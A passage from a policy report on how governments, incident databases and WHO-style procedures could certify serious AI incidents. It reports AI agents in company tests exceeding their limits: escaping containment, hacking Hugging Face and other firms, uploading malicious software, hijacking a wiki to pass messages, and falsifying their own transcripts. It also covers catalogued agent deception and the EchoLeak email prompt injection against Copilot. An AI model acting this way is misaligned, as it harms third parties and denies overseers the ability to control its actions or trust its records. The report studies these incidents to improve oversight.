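The legal basis is also narrow. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that the subpoena rests on a single state statute and cites no federal law. A deceptive trade practices case is mainly about whether a company misled consumers. OpenAI could have built dangerous agents without misleading its customers, or made false promises about agents that were harmless.

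Independence is the bigger problem. All 15 attorneys general in the coalition were Republicans, according to a CNN report carried by the local news outlet KQ2 (2026). When the office of Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced the subpoena, it accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight" before it had the documents it was demanding (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). OpenAI's oversight was poor, but "complete" seems overstated, because staff did investigate the alert of 27 June, though they misjudged it. Prosecutors are allowed to argue one side of a case, but a body that certifies incidents needs to look as if it could have reached the opposite conclusion.

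Alabama also wants OpenAI to identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, and to produce the related documents. The answers could confirm and add to what The New York Times reported about the two employees who warned executives. But employees who expect their names to reach a state prosecutor may be less willing to speak up, or may raise concerns in person instead of by email.

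### The European Commission's new powers

The European Commission is the only body in the table with both a specialist AI office and strong legal powers over AI companies. Until its enforcement powers began in August 2026, it also had to rely on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in the spring that OpenAI had given the Commission access to a new model, but officials were still hoping for access to Anthropic's Mythos. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once those powers began.

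Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover. Those powers took effect on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request. The Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations, according to Fortune (2026).

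The detailed rules followed on 10 August, and Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces them. The Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that run it. It can ask for every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also require the company to turn off logging that would show what the evaluators were doing.

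METR got nothing like this at OpenAI. The Commission could also publish more than METR, since OpenAI made the final decision on what METR published. The Commission normally has to protect trade secrets, but if it finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it can reject a company's confidentiality claim and publish after giving notice.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, and must consider whether the experts have had a contract with any AI company in the previous twelve months. This safeguard is sensible, but it could count against some of the people who know most about the July incident, including METR's investigators, who worked under an agreement with OpenAI.

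Europe also has something like a procedure for declaring an alarm. The AI Act set up a scientific panel, whose 60 independent experts advise the AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel can send the office a formal alert if a simple majority approves it. The alert must include relevant facts and a justification. It allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model and request measures.

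On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents involving loss of control. Its members include Hjalmar Wijk, who helped lead the METR investigation, and Marius Hobbhahn, who had called the July incident a wake-up call. The European Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions the meeting but no resulting alert. An alert goes to the AI Office, not the public, so it would not be a declaration by itself. But a published alert, backed by a majority of 60 named experts, would carry more weight than the personal opinions that circulated in July.

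### From a blog post to a formal inquiry

The Commission has used its powers cautiously. Officials told Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission on their incidents by 31 July (Foo, 2026). Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

On 1 September the Commission announced that it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (cited in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

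Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. But a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*), so the reported plan rests on unnamed sources.

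More than four months after the first briefings, the Commission, the body with the strongest powers, had published no findings about either company's incidents. The lack of a formal investigation only partly explains this, because the Commission can demand information and evaluate a model before it opens one. It may have been using some of these powers out of public view, and it may also have been short of staff. Before the new powers began, Pisonero Hernández reported that about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Fortune reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people.

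### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The Commission may also have hesitated because its authority is in doubt. MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, explains that the AI Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market or in service. The July incident began in a test, and OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that did most of the work.

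In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, explains that the Act is a product law, built around the moment a company places something on the market. It is unclear how such a law applies to a model that has never been on sale but has interacted with real systems. If the exemption covers these models, the Commission could investigate a chatbot that gave bad advice but perhaps not an unreleased model that broke into a company.

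The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares that companies must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then be punishing the company for neglecting its duty to assess risk, and the test itself could remain exempt.

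The exemption looks weakest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and was already on sale. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Herbosch sits on the scientific panel and so is a friendly critic. If the duty to report depends on whether a released model took part, a company could have a worse accident with an unreleased model and not have to report it to the Commission.

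The Commission has already treated at least one testing incident as reportable. Soares reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an episode in May, when OpenAI's models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public service for sharing software. This shows how the Commission interprets the Act, but the Commission isn't a neutral interpreter. When asked in September whether Europe needed new safeguards, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place". If the exemption turned out to cover the July tests, the Commission would have to explain why its main AI law had missed them. A court could settle more convincingly whether the exemption applies.

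### Why governments might shade a finding

Apart from a few state-backed models, governments don't sell AI, but many want a successful AI industry. When Marshall issued Alabama's subpoena, he said states should protect consumers while fostering innovation and ensuring "America's global competitiveness". The European AI Office has a similar double role. In the autumn, it questioned American AI companies while inviting their European competitors to present their products to a network of innovation centres. An American company could fairly ask whether a European firm would get the same treatment, and nobody will know until a European model causes a comparable incident.

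AISI and CAISI, like METR, could lose access if they embarrassed a company. AISI's report is mildly reassuring, since it named both companies' models within a week. But AISI took much of the blame itself, so the companies had less to object to than if it had accused them of hiding something.

Government secrecy can make a sound finding impossible to check. OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages, which OpenAI reported to the Commission. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission confirmed receiving the report but would not say when. Companies must report such incidents without undue delay, so outsiders need the date to judge whether OpenAI complied. A government that withholds such basic details will find it hard to persuade sceptics with evidence they can't see.

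Government bodies are also subject to political control. AISI and CAISI both sit inside government departments, whose ministers can change their instructions, as happened when CAISI was given its new name and duties. Marshall is an elected politician. This doesn't mean that officials falsify findings, and AISI was quite frank about its own mistakes. But a government can influence what the public hears less visibly, by choosing which incidents to investigate and when to publish. So a government body's silence is reassuring only if people know that it investigated.

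### Would a rival state believe it?

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. It found that they lagged behind American models and that attackers could hijack agents built on them much more easily. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof of American dominance. The measurements may well be right, but few officials in Beijing would have taken safety advice that was also used to promote American AI. Chinese officials would probably also reject an American declaration that a Chinese model had caused a warning shot, whatever the evidence.

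A government body's declaration should be more credible abroad when it is against its own country's industry, just as a company's damaging admissions are easier to believe than its excuses. If CAISI announced that an American company had lost control of its agents, Chinese officials would have little reason to think CAISI had made the story up. They might still suspect its motives, for instance if Washington used the announcement to justify new limits on China's access to AI.

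Chinese media have readily repeated bad news about American companies. The day after Bloomberg's story, *两家美国人工智能公司Athropic和OpenAI面临欧盟调查* (2026), from the Guangzhou news app 羊城派, relayed a report by China's state broadcaster on the planned European investigations. The headline identifies the two companies as American. Chinese outlets risk nothing by repeating a story that embarrasses a rival, so their treatment of a European finding against DeepSeek would be more informative.

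A group of experts from different countries might be harder to dismiss. The EU's scientific panel allows at most three members of any one nationality, and its members include Americans and a researcher from China, all serving in a personal capacity. But the European Commission appoints them, so the panel is less neutral than an international body would be.

Evidence that a rival's own experts can examine would probably do more to convince the rival than any choice of messenger. Some of the agents' activity in AISI's tests took place in public on GitHub. AISI and GitHub then removed what the agents had left behind, sensibly, because some of it was malicious. A government could keep a secure copy of such material and let the rival's experts inspect it.

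## What can incident databases establish?

The maintainers of an incident database don't need anyone's permission, because they collect what companies, journalists and courts have already made public. They can cover AI companies that refuse to admit evaluators and countries that have no AI institute. But they usually learn of an event only after somebody else has announced it.

The best-known incident databases are the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project with human editors, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which relies largely on AI models and is run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. A third, the AIAAIC Repository, covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation.

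### How an event becomes an entry

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a source, such as a news article, a court filing or a company's disclosure. If the database already has the event, an editor adds the source to the existing record. For a new record, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between the two, harm or near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials.

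The guide defines near harm narrowly. It counts a case where a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually not one where the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. It also presumes that errors don't count if they stay inside testing and have no consequences. These rules are sensible for a database of harm, but they could exclude near misses that a declaring body would want to know about. The 5 July takeover of one of OpenAI's internal services would be a borderline case.

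The editor gives the incident a number, a date and a description of about 500 characters, and lists the alleged developer, deployer and victims. The editor marks disputed claims with "reportedly" or "allegedly", but can state a claim directly if a company admits it or a court formally finds it to be true. A claim settled without an admission remains an allegation. According to the guide, the database "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim".

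The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automatic. It starts with Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same story. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, about 1,000 of these groups a day concern AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discards those that look irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o then sorts the rest into incidents (events that caused harm), hazards (events that plausibly could cause harm), and unrelated news. The models also classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. Another OpenAI model writes the summary from three articles and checks whether the event matches an older entry.

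The OECD's method has no step for marking individual claims as disputed. Instead, every entry carries the same warning that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views, and the OECD says it doesn't verify the underlying reports.

AIAAIC asks for the submitter's real name, a description and a date on its public form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and reviews each submission against its user guide. It is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in controversies caused partly by secrecy about a system. It can therefore record a dispute without deciding that an AI system hurt anyone. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which proposes a new database for AI agents, lists AIAAIC's main categories as risk, harm, sector, system and governance.

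### How they recorded the Hugging Face incident

The AI Incident Database has a single record of the attack, Incident 1604, with 12 reports attached. Its entry, *OpenAI Models Reportedly Compromised Hugging Face Production Infrastructure During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, gives the date as 11 July, which the editor inferred from Hugging Face's account. Dated notes cover developments from Hugging Face's disclosure to a technical reconstruction that researchers at Parse published on 25 September. According to the notes, the agents created nearly a million shortened web links for use in the attack. OpenAI said Parse's findings were consistent with activity it was already investigating.

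The record is careful but incomplete. Its 12 reports include neither METR and Redwood's investigation nor OpenAI's technical report, the two most detailed accounts of what the agents did. The record also lists an "unidentified pre-release OpenAI model", a description that OpenAI corrected in July. Someone who read only this page would learn the correct outline of events but little about the agents' motives.

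The OECD's monitor made at least seven entries for one attack between 21 July and 6 September, mainly because it adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that the system will probably treat later articles as a separate event. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), the second entry, correctly dates the attack to 11–13 July. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), added a day later, dates it to 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement.

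Other entries combine events that should be separate. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) reads as though models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all attacked outside platforms, "notably Hugging Face". The first entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), says no customer data was stolen. That claim at least needs qualifying, because Hugging Face later reported that the agent had opened five customer datasets. The monitor writes its summary when it adds an entry, so early mistakes can easily remain.

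No AIAAIC entry for the attack is easy to find, though there may be one.

### What the counts measure

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 14,530 incidents and hazards in the OECD's monitor in spring 2026. By early December, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had reached about 19,660, more than a third above its spring total. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew 1,478 entries from AIAAIC.

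| Collection | Latest available count | What one entry represents | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,460 in spring 2026; numbering had passed 1,600 by the summer | An event that allegedly caused harm or near harm | One record |
| OECD monitor | About 19,660 in December 2026 | A group of news stories about actual or possible harm | At least seven entries |
| AIAAIC | 1,478 in a dataset from early 2026 | An incident or controversy | No entry readily found |
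| METR's catalogue | 44 | An agent deliberately acting against its user's intentions | The version with 44 cases is older than the attack |

The OECD's total is so much larger partly because it includes things people wouldn't ordinarily call incidents. Of the 20 newest entries in early December, 12 were hazards, including public warnings from the head of MI6, Bill Gates and Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Five of the 20 were about the worry that AI might break widely used encryption, and two of those five covered the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. None of the five involved an actual breach. The OECD describes the tool as an "automated media discourse monitor", which is a fair description.

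The number of new entries in an incident database can rise while the danger falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems cause 1,000 harmful events one year and the press covers 5% of them. The next year there are 800 events, but the press covers 10% because AI has become a bigger story. A database that relies on the press would grow from 50 new entries to 80, a 60% rise, although harmful events had fallen by 20%. If the database also splits big stories into several entries, the rise will look even steeper.

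The bias can also run the other way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that underreporting is the larger problem, because journalists lose interest in AI failures as they become routine. *A pragmatic classification framework* argues that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much harm goes unreported. That may well be right about the total, but the trend in recorded incidents is still unreliable because it depends on how coverage changes from year to year.

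The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is little reassurance, because the share would also fall if newspapers published more stories about AI companies' stock prices.

Incident databases are more likely to miss some kinds of event than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) finds that they overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event that anyone can report. For warning shots, the worst gap is probably in coverage of what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic took months to notice its own models' break-ins, and no newspaper could have covered them in the meantime.

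### METR's graded catalogue

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases based on what the agent did, whether or not it hurt anyone. It sorts both overreach and deceptiveness into four tiers, according to how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. These tiers suit a declaring body better than a category such as "economic harm", because a harmless act of deception may be stronger evidence of future risk than an expensive mistake.

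METR also has better evidence for some of its cases. Eighteen of the 44 come from its own tests, two from companies that shared them privately, and 24 from public documents. METR picked the 18 as the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions, so they aren't a representative sample.

Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have more cases only because it published more detail, so ranking companies by these counts could penalize it for disclosure.

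Claude Opus 4.7 assigned the final scores and is also the model in seven of the cases. METR publishes its rubric, prompts and scores, so anyone who suspects the scores favor Claude can repeat the grading with another model.

Unlike a simple count of incidents, the grades provide a baseline for judging whether later incidents are worse. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs. The agents in July went at least somewhat further, since some of them falsified parts of their own transcripts.

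### The databases on the five tests

The databases' main weakness is their limited access to evidence. Ezell and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor work from news articles and lack activity logs and details of the AI system and the tools it used. This limits what even a very competent editor can do. In one example they cite, a self-driving vehicle has two accidents, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. Without more detail, a database could attribute both to the same cause.

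The three databases do better on independence. None of them sells AI models or relies on an AI company's goodwill to get its material. But they have interests of their own. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, sought sponsorship from companies that sell AI safety and compliance services, offering them "direct input into the development of the database". Frightening incidents are good for those companies' business. There is no sign that a sponsor has influenced an entry, but keeping sponsors out of decisions about individual incidents would still be wise.

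Another problem is that the OECD's monitor uses OpenAI's models to decide whether OpenAI's conduct counts as an incident. The models labelled the July attack an incident from the first entry, so they don't seem biased in OpenAI's favour. Checking their classifications with another company's model would still be an easy precaution.

None of the databases has a mandate to give a binding verdict. Their accuracy is also hard to judge, because an entry that says something "reportedly" happened can hardly be wrong. The same caution means that an entry adds little to the evidence behind it. The OECD's seven entries all rest on press coverage of much the same disclosures, so they don't count as seven separate confirmations. The absence of an entry is even less informative, and Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat a lack of records as a lack of incidents.

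### A common record

Incident databases are more useful for recording events than for certifying them. Editors of the AI Incident Database are supposed to save the full text of a source where they can, so a company's original wording should survive if the company later rewrites its page. The database also keeps the company's responses alongside the press reports.

An incident number prevents a good deal of confusion. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, which introduced the database, names the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system as one of its models. That system gives each publicly known software flaw an identifier that everyone can use. "Incident 1604" could likewise identify an attack whose reported start dates range from May to 22 July, but only if companies, regulators and investigators used the number too.

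A shared list can also reveal patterns. The AI Incident Database gives a separate number, 1629, to a test in which an Anthropic model reportedly scanned about 9,000 internet targets and broke into a real company's application. Another record covers the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded. Each company could plausibly blame its own faulty test, but it is much harder to believe the problem is one company's bad luck when the records are side by side. The guide lets editors link related incidents for this purpose without treating them as one event.

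In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hoffmann (2025) used more than 200 of the database's incidents to identify six routes by which AI causes harm, then checked them against a random sample of 200. Hoffmann also found that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly connected to a model's capability. This is a reason to watch more than just the most advanced models, but past harms that reached the press provide little evidence about whether a much more capable system could cause a catastrophe.

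METR's collection of small incidents came closer to anticipating a large one, the July attack. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The July attack fits both findings.

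### Collecting what an investigator would need

In 2025, Ezell and colleagues proposed sorting the causes of incidents involving AI agents into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built and trained the agent. Contextual factors come from its task, tools and surroundings. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though the term doesn't imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

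In the Hugging Face incident, training that rewarded cheating would be a system factor, and the possibly unsolvable tasks would be a contextual factor. The agents' false belief that the scorer would check their methods would be a cognitive error. The framework gives investigators a list of explanations to test and the evidence needed to test each one, but it doesn't establish which mattered most.

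That evidence includes the prompts, the agent's reasoning and actions, the exact version of the model, records of changes to the system, and details of every tool the agent used. Ezell and colleagues would put the less sensitive parts in the incident report and have companies keep the rest for investigators who ask. For serious incidents, they also recommend giving investigators secure access to the same version of the model so they can reconstruct what happened.

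Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal private data. Public notices explained what could go wrong, but not whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Those failures might need different fixes, and outsiders would need the logs and reasoning records to tell which had occurred.

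Companies also have to keep the records long enough. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic's staff found the January break-in only in August, in a test transcript that had survived. Had it happened while a customer was using Claude, Anthropic might have deleted the evidence under the 30-day rule long before anyone looked. Longer storage reduces users' privacy, so Ezell and colleagues suggest reserving it for riskier uses, such as agents that handle money.

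*The Agent Incident Registry* would require each entry to describe the mechanism by which the agent failed, which it says existing databases don't explicitly record. This should make entries more useful to people who design safety tests. But the registry draws on incidents that somebody has already disclosed, and an editor can't describe a mechanism that the company hasn't revealed. CSET has proposed combining reports from the public with voluntary and mandatory reporting to an independent body. Mandatory reports could give that body evidence that no journalist has seen, including near misses that a company would rather not announce.

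## How are disease outbreaks declared international emergencies?

Unlike AI incidents, disease outbreaks have a body whose recognised job is to say when one is serious. That body is the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations. The International Health Regulations (IHR), which bind 197 parties, allow the head of WHO to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", or international emergency for short. WHO has declared nine since governments adopted the current regulations in 2005.

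### How an outbreak reaches WHO

A government that learns of a worrying outbreak has to answer four yes-or-no questions, set out in Annex 2 of the regulations:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If any two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. It must always report smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus, and any new subtype of human flu, whatever the answers. For some other diseases, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, it must always go through the questions but may conclude that the outbreak doesn't qualify.

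Officials can answer these questions before they know what is making people ill. Similarly, Hugging Face could have said on 16 July that its break-in was serious and unusual, although it didn't know whose agents were responsible. But words like "serious" and "significant" leave room for judgement, and the officials who interpret them work for the government that has the most to lose.

WHO can use reports from doctors, charities, journalists or anyone else. It must ask the government concerned to verify such a report, and the government has 24 hours to give an initial reply. WHO can keep a source's name confidential if it has good reason to. If the government refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO should tell other countries what it knows.

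WHO has less freedom to share what governments report to it themselves. It generally cannot tell other countries until it declares an emergency, confirms international spread or finds that local control is likely to fail. Even then, it can inform the public only if other information about the outbreak is already public, so a leak can allow WHO to publish a more reliable account.

### Who decides

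The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency. To qualify, an event must be extraordinary, pose a risk of disease spreading to other countries, and potentially require a coordinated international response. The standard for notifying WHO is lower, so governments report many outbreaks that are never declared international emergencies.

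The Director-General consults the affected government and normally convenes an Emergency Committee of experts chosen for that outbreak. The committee should include at least one expert nominated by the affected government. The government can also present its case to the committee but can't postpone the meeting. If the government and the Director-General still disagree after 48 hours, the committee gives its view, and the Director-General can then declare an emergency even if the government objects.

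WHO now has to publish the committee's views and its members' names. During the 2009 flu pandemic it kept the names confidential to shield members from pressure, but this added to critics' suspicion that drug companies had influenced the advice. In 2011, a review led by Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy.

### What a declaration compels

A declaration compels governments to do very little. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which the regulations define as non-binding advice. They expire after three months unless renewed. WHO can't fine a government for ignoring them or send investigators into a country that refuses entry. A government that goes further than WHO advises, for instance by turning travellers away, has to explain its scientific reasons, and WHO can then ask it to reconsider.

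In 2014 and 2020 many governments restricted travel from affected countries against WHO's advice. WHO's most recent declaration, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), told countries not to close their borders, because closures push people towards unmonitored crossings. An expert quoted in the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine's *Why the WHO has declared an Ebola emergency* said the declaration was meant to improve coordination, not to signal an immediate risk to the global public. But a health minister deciding whether to report an outbreak has to consider how neighbouring countries will actually respond, whatever WHO advises. An AI company has a similar problem if reporting an incident honestly brings prosecutors and cancelled contracts.

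A declaration gives WHO duties of its own, such as assessing what medical supplies countries need and helping countries get them. Beyond that, its effect depends on whether governments and donors take notice.

### Late for Ebola

WHO has taken anywhere from two days to almost a year to declare an emergency.

| Outbreak | First official public report | Declaration | Days between | What the Emergency Committee advised |
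|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | In favour, unanimously, at its first meeting |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 | Against at three meetings, then in favour |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | Divided, then in favour a week later |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 | Against, then divided |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 | In favour, after the declaration |

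In 2014 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) was treating Ebola patients in Guinea. On 31 March it called the epidemic unprecedented, and the next day a WHO spokesman described the outbreak as still relatively small. On 21 June MSF said the epidemic was out of control. WHO declared an emergency seven weeks later, when more than 900 people had died.

This delay occurred before the Emergency Committee was involved. Only the Director-General can convene the committee, and Margaret Chan, who then held the post, did not do so until August. At its first meeting, on 6 August, the committee unanimously supported a declaration. Internal documents obtained by the Associated Press show that WHO staff had discussed a declaration in early June and worried that the affected countries might see it as a hostile act. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking concluded in 2015 that the delay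 was unjustifiable. It suggested an intermediate level of alert, so that WHO could warn the world sooner without declaring a full emergency.

MSF is a charity with no mandate to declare an emergency, and WHO could have suspected it of exaggerating to attract donations. But MSF's evidence came from its own patients, and WHO could have checked it.

WHO was even slower with the next large Ebola outbreak, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). In April 2019 the committee advised against a declaration because it saw no "added benefit" in one, though the regulations do not list this as a criterion. In June, with more than 1,400 people dead and cases confirmed in Uganda, it again advised against a declaration. WHO's reasons included the risk of damaging the DRC's economy. WHO declared an emergency in July, days after a case appeared in Goma, a city with an international airport.

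The committee had been asked whether the outbreak met a definition, but it based its answer partly on whether saying so would help. That is sensible to consider when choosing a response. But if a body stays silent whenever it thinks an announcement would do no good, people can no longer judge from its silence how serious the event is.

### Divided over COVID-19 and mpox

WHO first heard about COVID-19 on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the Wuhan health authority's website and a report on ProMED, an online service that shares news of outbreaks. WHO asked China for verification the next day and received information on 3 January. On 5 January it publicly reported a pneumonia of unknown cause.

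The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January and split about evenly. Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency, partly because they had to choose between a full emergency and nothing. The committee met again on 30 January and supported a declaration, which the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, made the same day. In that week confirmed cases worldwide had grown from under 600 to more than 7,800, although some of the increase came from testing catching up with earlier infections.

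An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the COVID-19 emergency on 22 January 2020, about a week before it did. The panel was much more critical of the month after the declaration, when most governments did little. That month of inaction probably mattered more than the week's delay, because an earlier declaration would have helped only if governments had acted on it, and their response in February suggests they might not have.

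Pressure from the affected state is harder to measure. The Associated Press reported in 2020 that WHO officials had complained privately about how slowly China was sharing data, while WHO praised China in public. WHO may have had good reason to praise China, since it needed China's cooperation to get any data. METR faced a milder version of the same problem with OpenAI. The 2021 panel wanted WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's prior approval.

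On 23 July 2022, WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared mpox an emergency without the support of WHO's emergency committee. The committee had advised against a declaration in June and couldn't agree in July, when, by Tedros's count, nine members were against and six were in favour. At the time of the declaration, WHO knew of more than 16,000 cases but only five deaths.

The outbreak faded, and WHO ended the emergency in May 2023. Sceptics can reasonably argue that Tedros overreacted, and supporters that the warning helped people protect themselves, and the outcome can't easily settle which is right. But everyone knew who had made the decision, how the experts had divided and what the published standard was, so critics could at least challenge Tedros on his specific reasons.

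### A new top level, and a declaration in two days

On 1 June 2024 WHO's member states created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024) defines it as an international emergency caused by a communicable disease. The disease must also be spreading widely across several countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing each of these. Finally, it must require rapid international action involving whole governments and societies.

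The new level took effect on 19 September 2025, except in eleven countries that rejected the amendments. These included the United States, and some rejected the amendments only until their parliaments could vote.

Governments also rejected a proposed "early action alert" for outbreaks that fall short of an international emergency. The reviewers of the 2014 delay and the divided committee of January 2020 had both wanted a lower level of alert, so it is odd that governments added a higher one instead. Governments may have feared that WHO would use a lower level more often and that these alerts would harm their countries.

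The first declaration under the amended rules came in May 2026. According to WHO, the DRC announced an outbreak on 15 May after laboratory tests found Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola virus, in eight samples. Uganda confirmed an imported case the same day. On 17 May, Tedros declared an international emergency and said that it was not a pandemic emergency. He said in remarks published by WHO (2026) that this was the first time a Director-General had made a declaration before convening the committee. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with both decisions, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

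WHO gave its reasons for the declaration criterion by criterion. The DRC had only eight confirmed cases, but also 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and the two confirmed patients in Uganda's capital had no apparent link to each other. WHO inferred that the outbreak was potentially much larger than the official count, but admitted to "significant uncertainties" about how many people had the virus and where.

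WHO's statement first listed a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the DRC's capital, but a second test came back negative. WHO corrected the statement the same day and added a note showing the old and new wording. Any body that decides within two days will make mistakes like this, so it should avoid basing its conclusion on a single observation.

Tedros could move this quickly partly because both governments cooperated. WHO thanked them for their "frankness". The 2026 case is therefore not evidence of how fast WHO would act against a government that objected.

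The quick declaration did not bring the epidemic under control. By mid-August there were more than 5,000 confirmed cases, and Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026) quotes Tedros saying the epidemic "had a big head start". WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November. WHO extended the emergency on 18 November and was still calling for better security and faster research at the end of the month (WHO, 2026).

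The virus had been spreading for some time before anyone identified it, and no declaration procedure can make up for late detection.

### What an AI body could borrow

The most useful feature of WHO's system is probably that governments must report events on a lower standard than WHO uses to declare an emergency. The reporting standard is fairly low, and officials can apply it in a day. An AI company could likewise report a near miss without conceding that it was a warning shot. Under such a system, OpenAI might have reported the 5 July takeover of one of its internal services to an outside body.

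Giving the final decision to one named person also seems wise. A divided committee can put off a decision, as one did in January 2020, but in 2022 Tedros could break the deadlock and take the blame if the decision turned out badly. The danger is that this person may fail to raise the question, as happened for months in 2014. The EU partly addresses this danger for AI by letting a majority of its scientific panel send the AI Office a formal alert.

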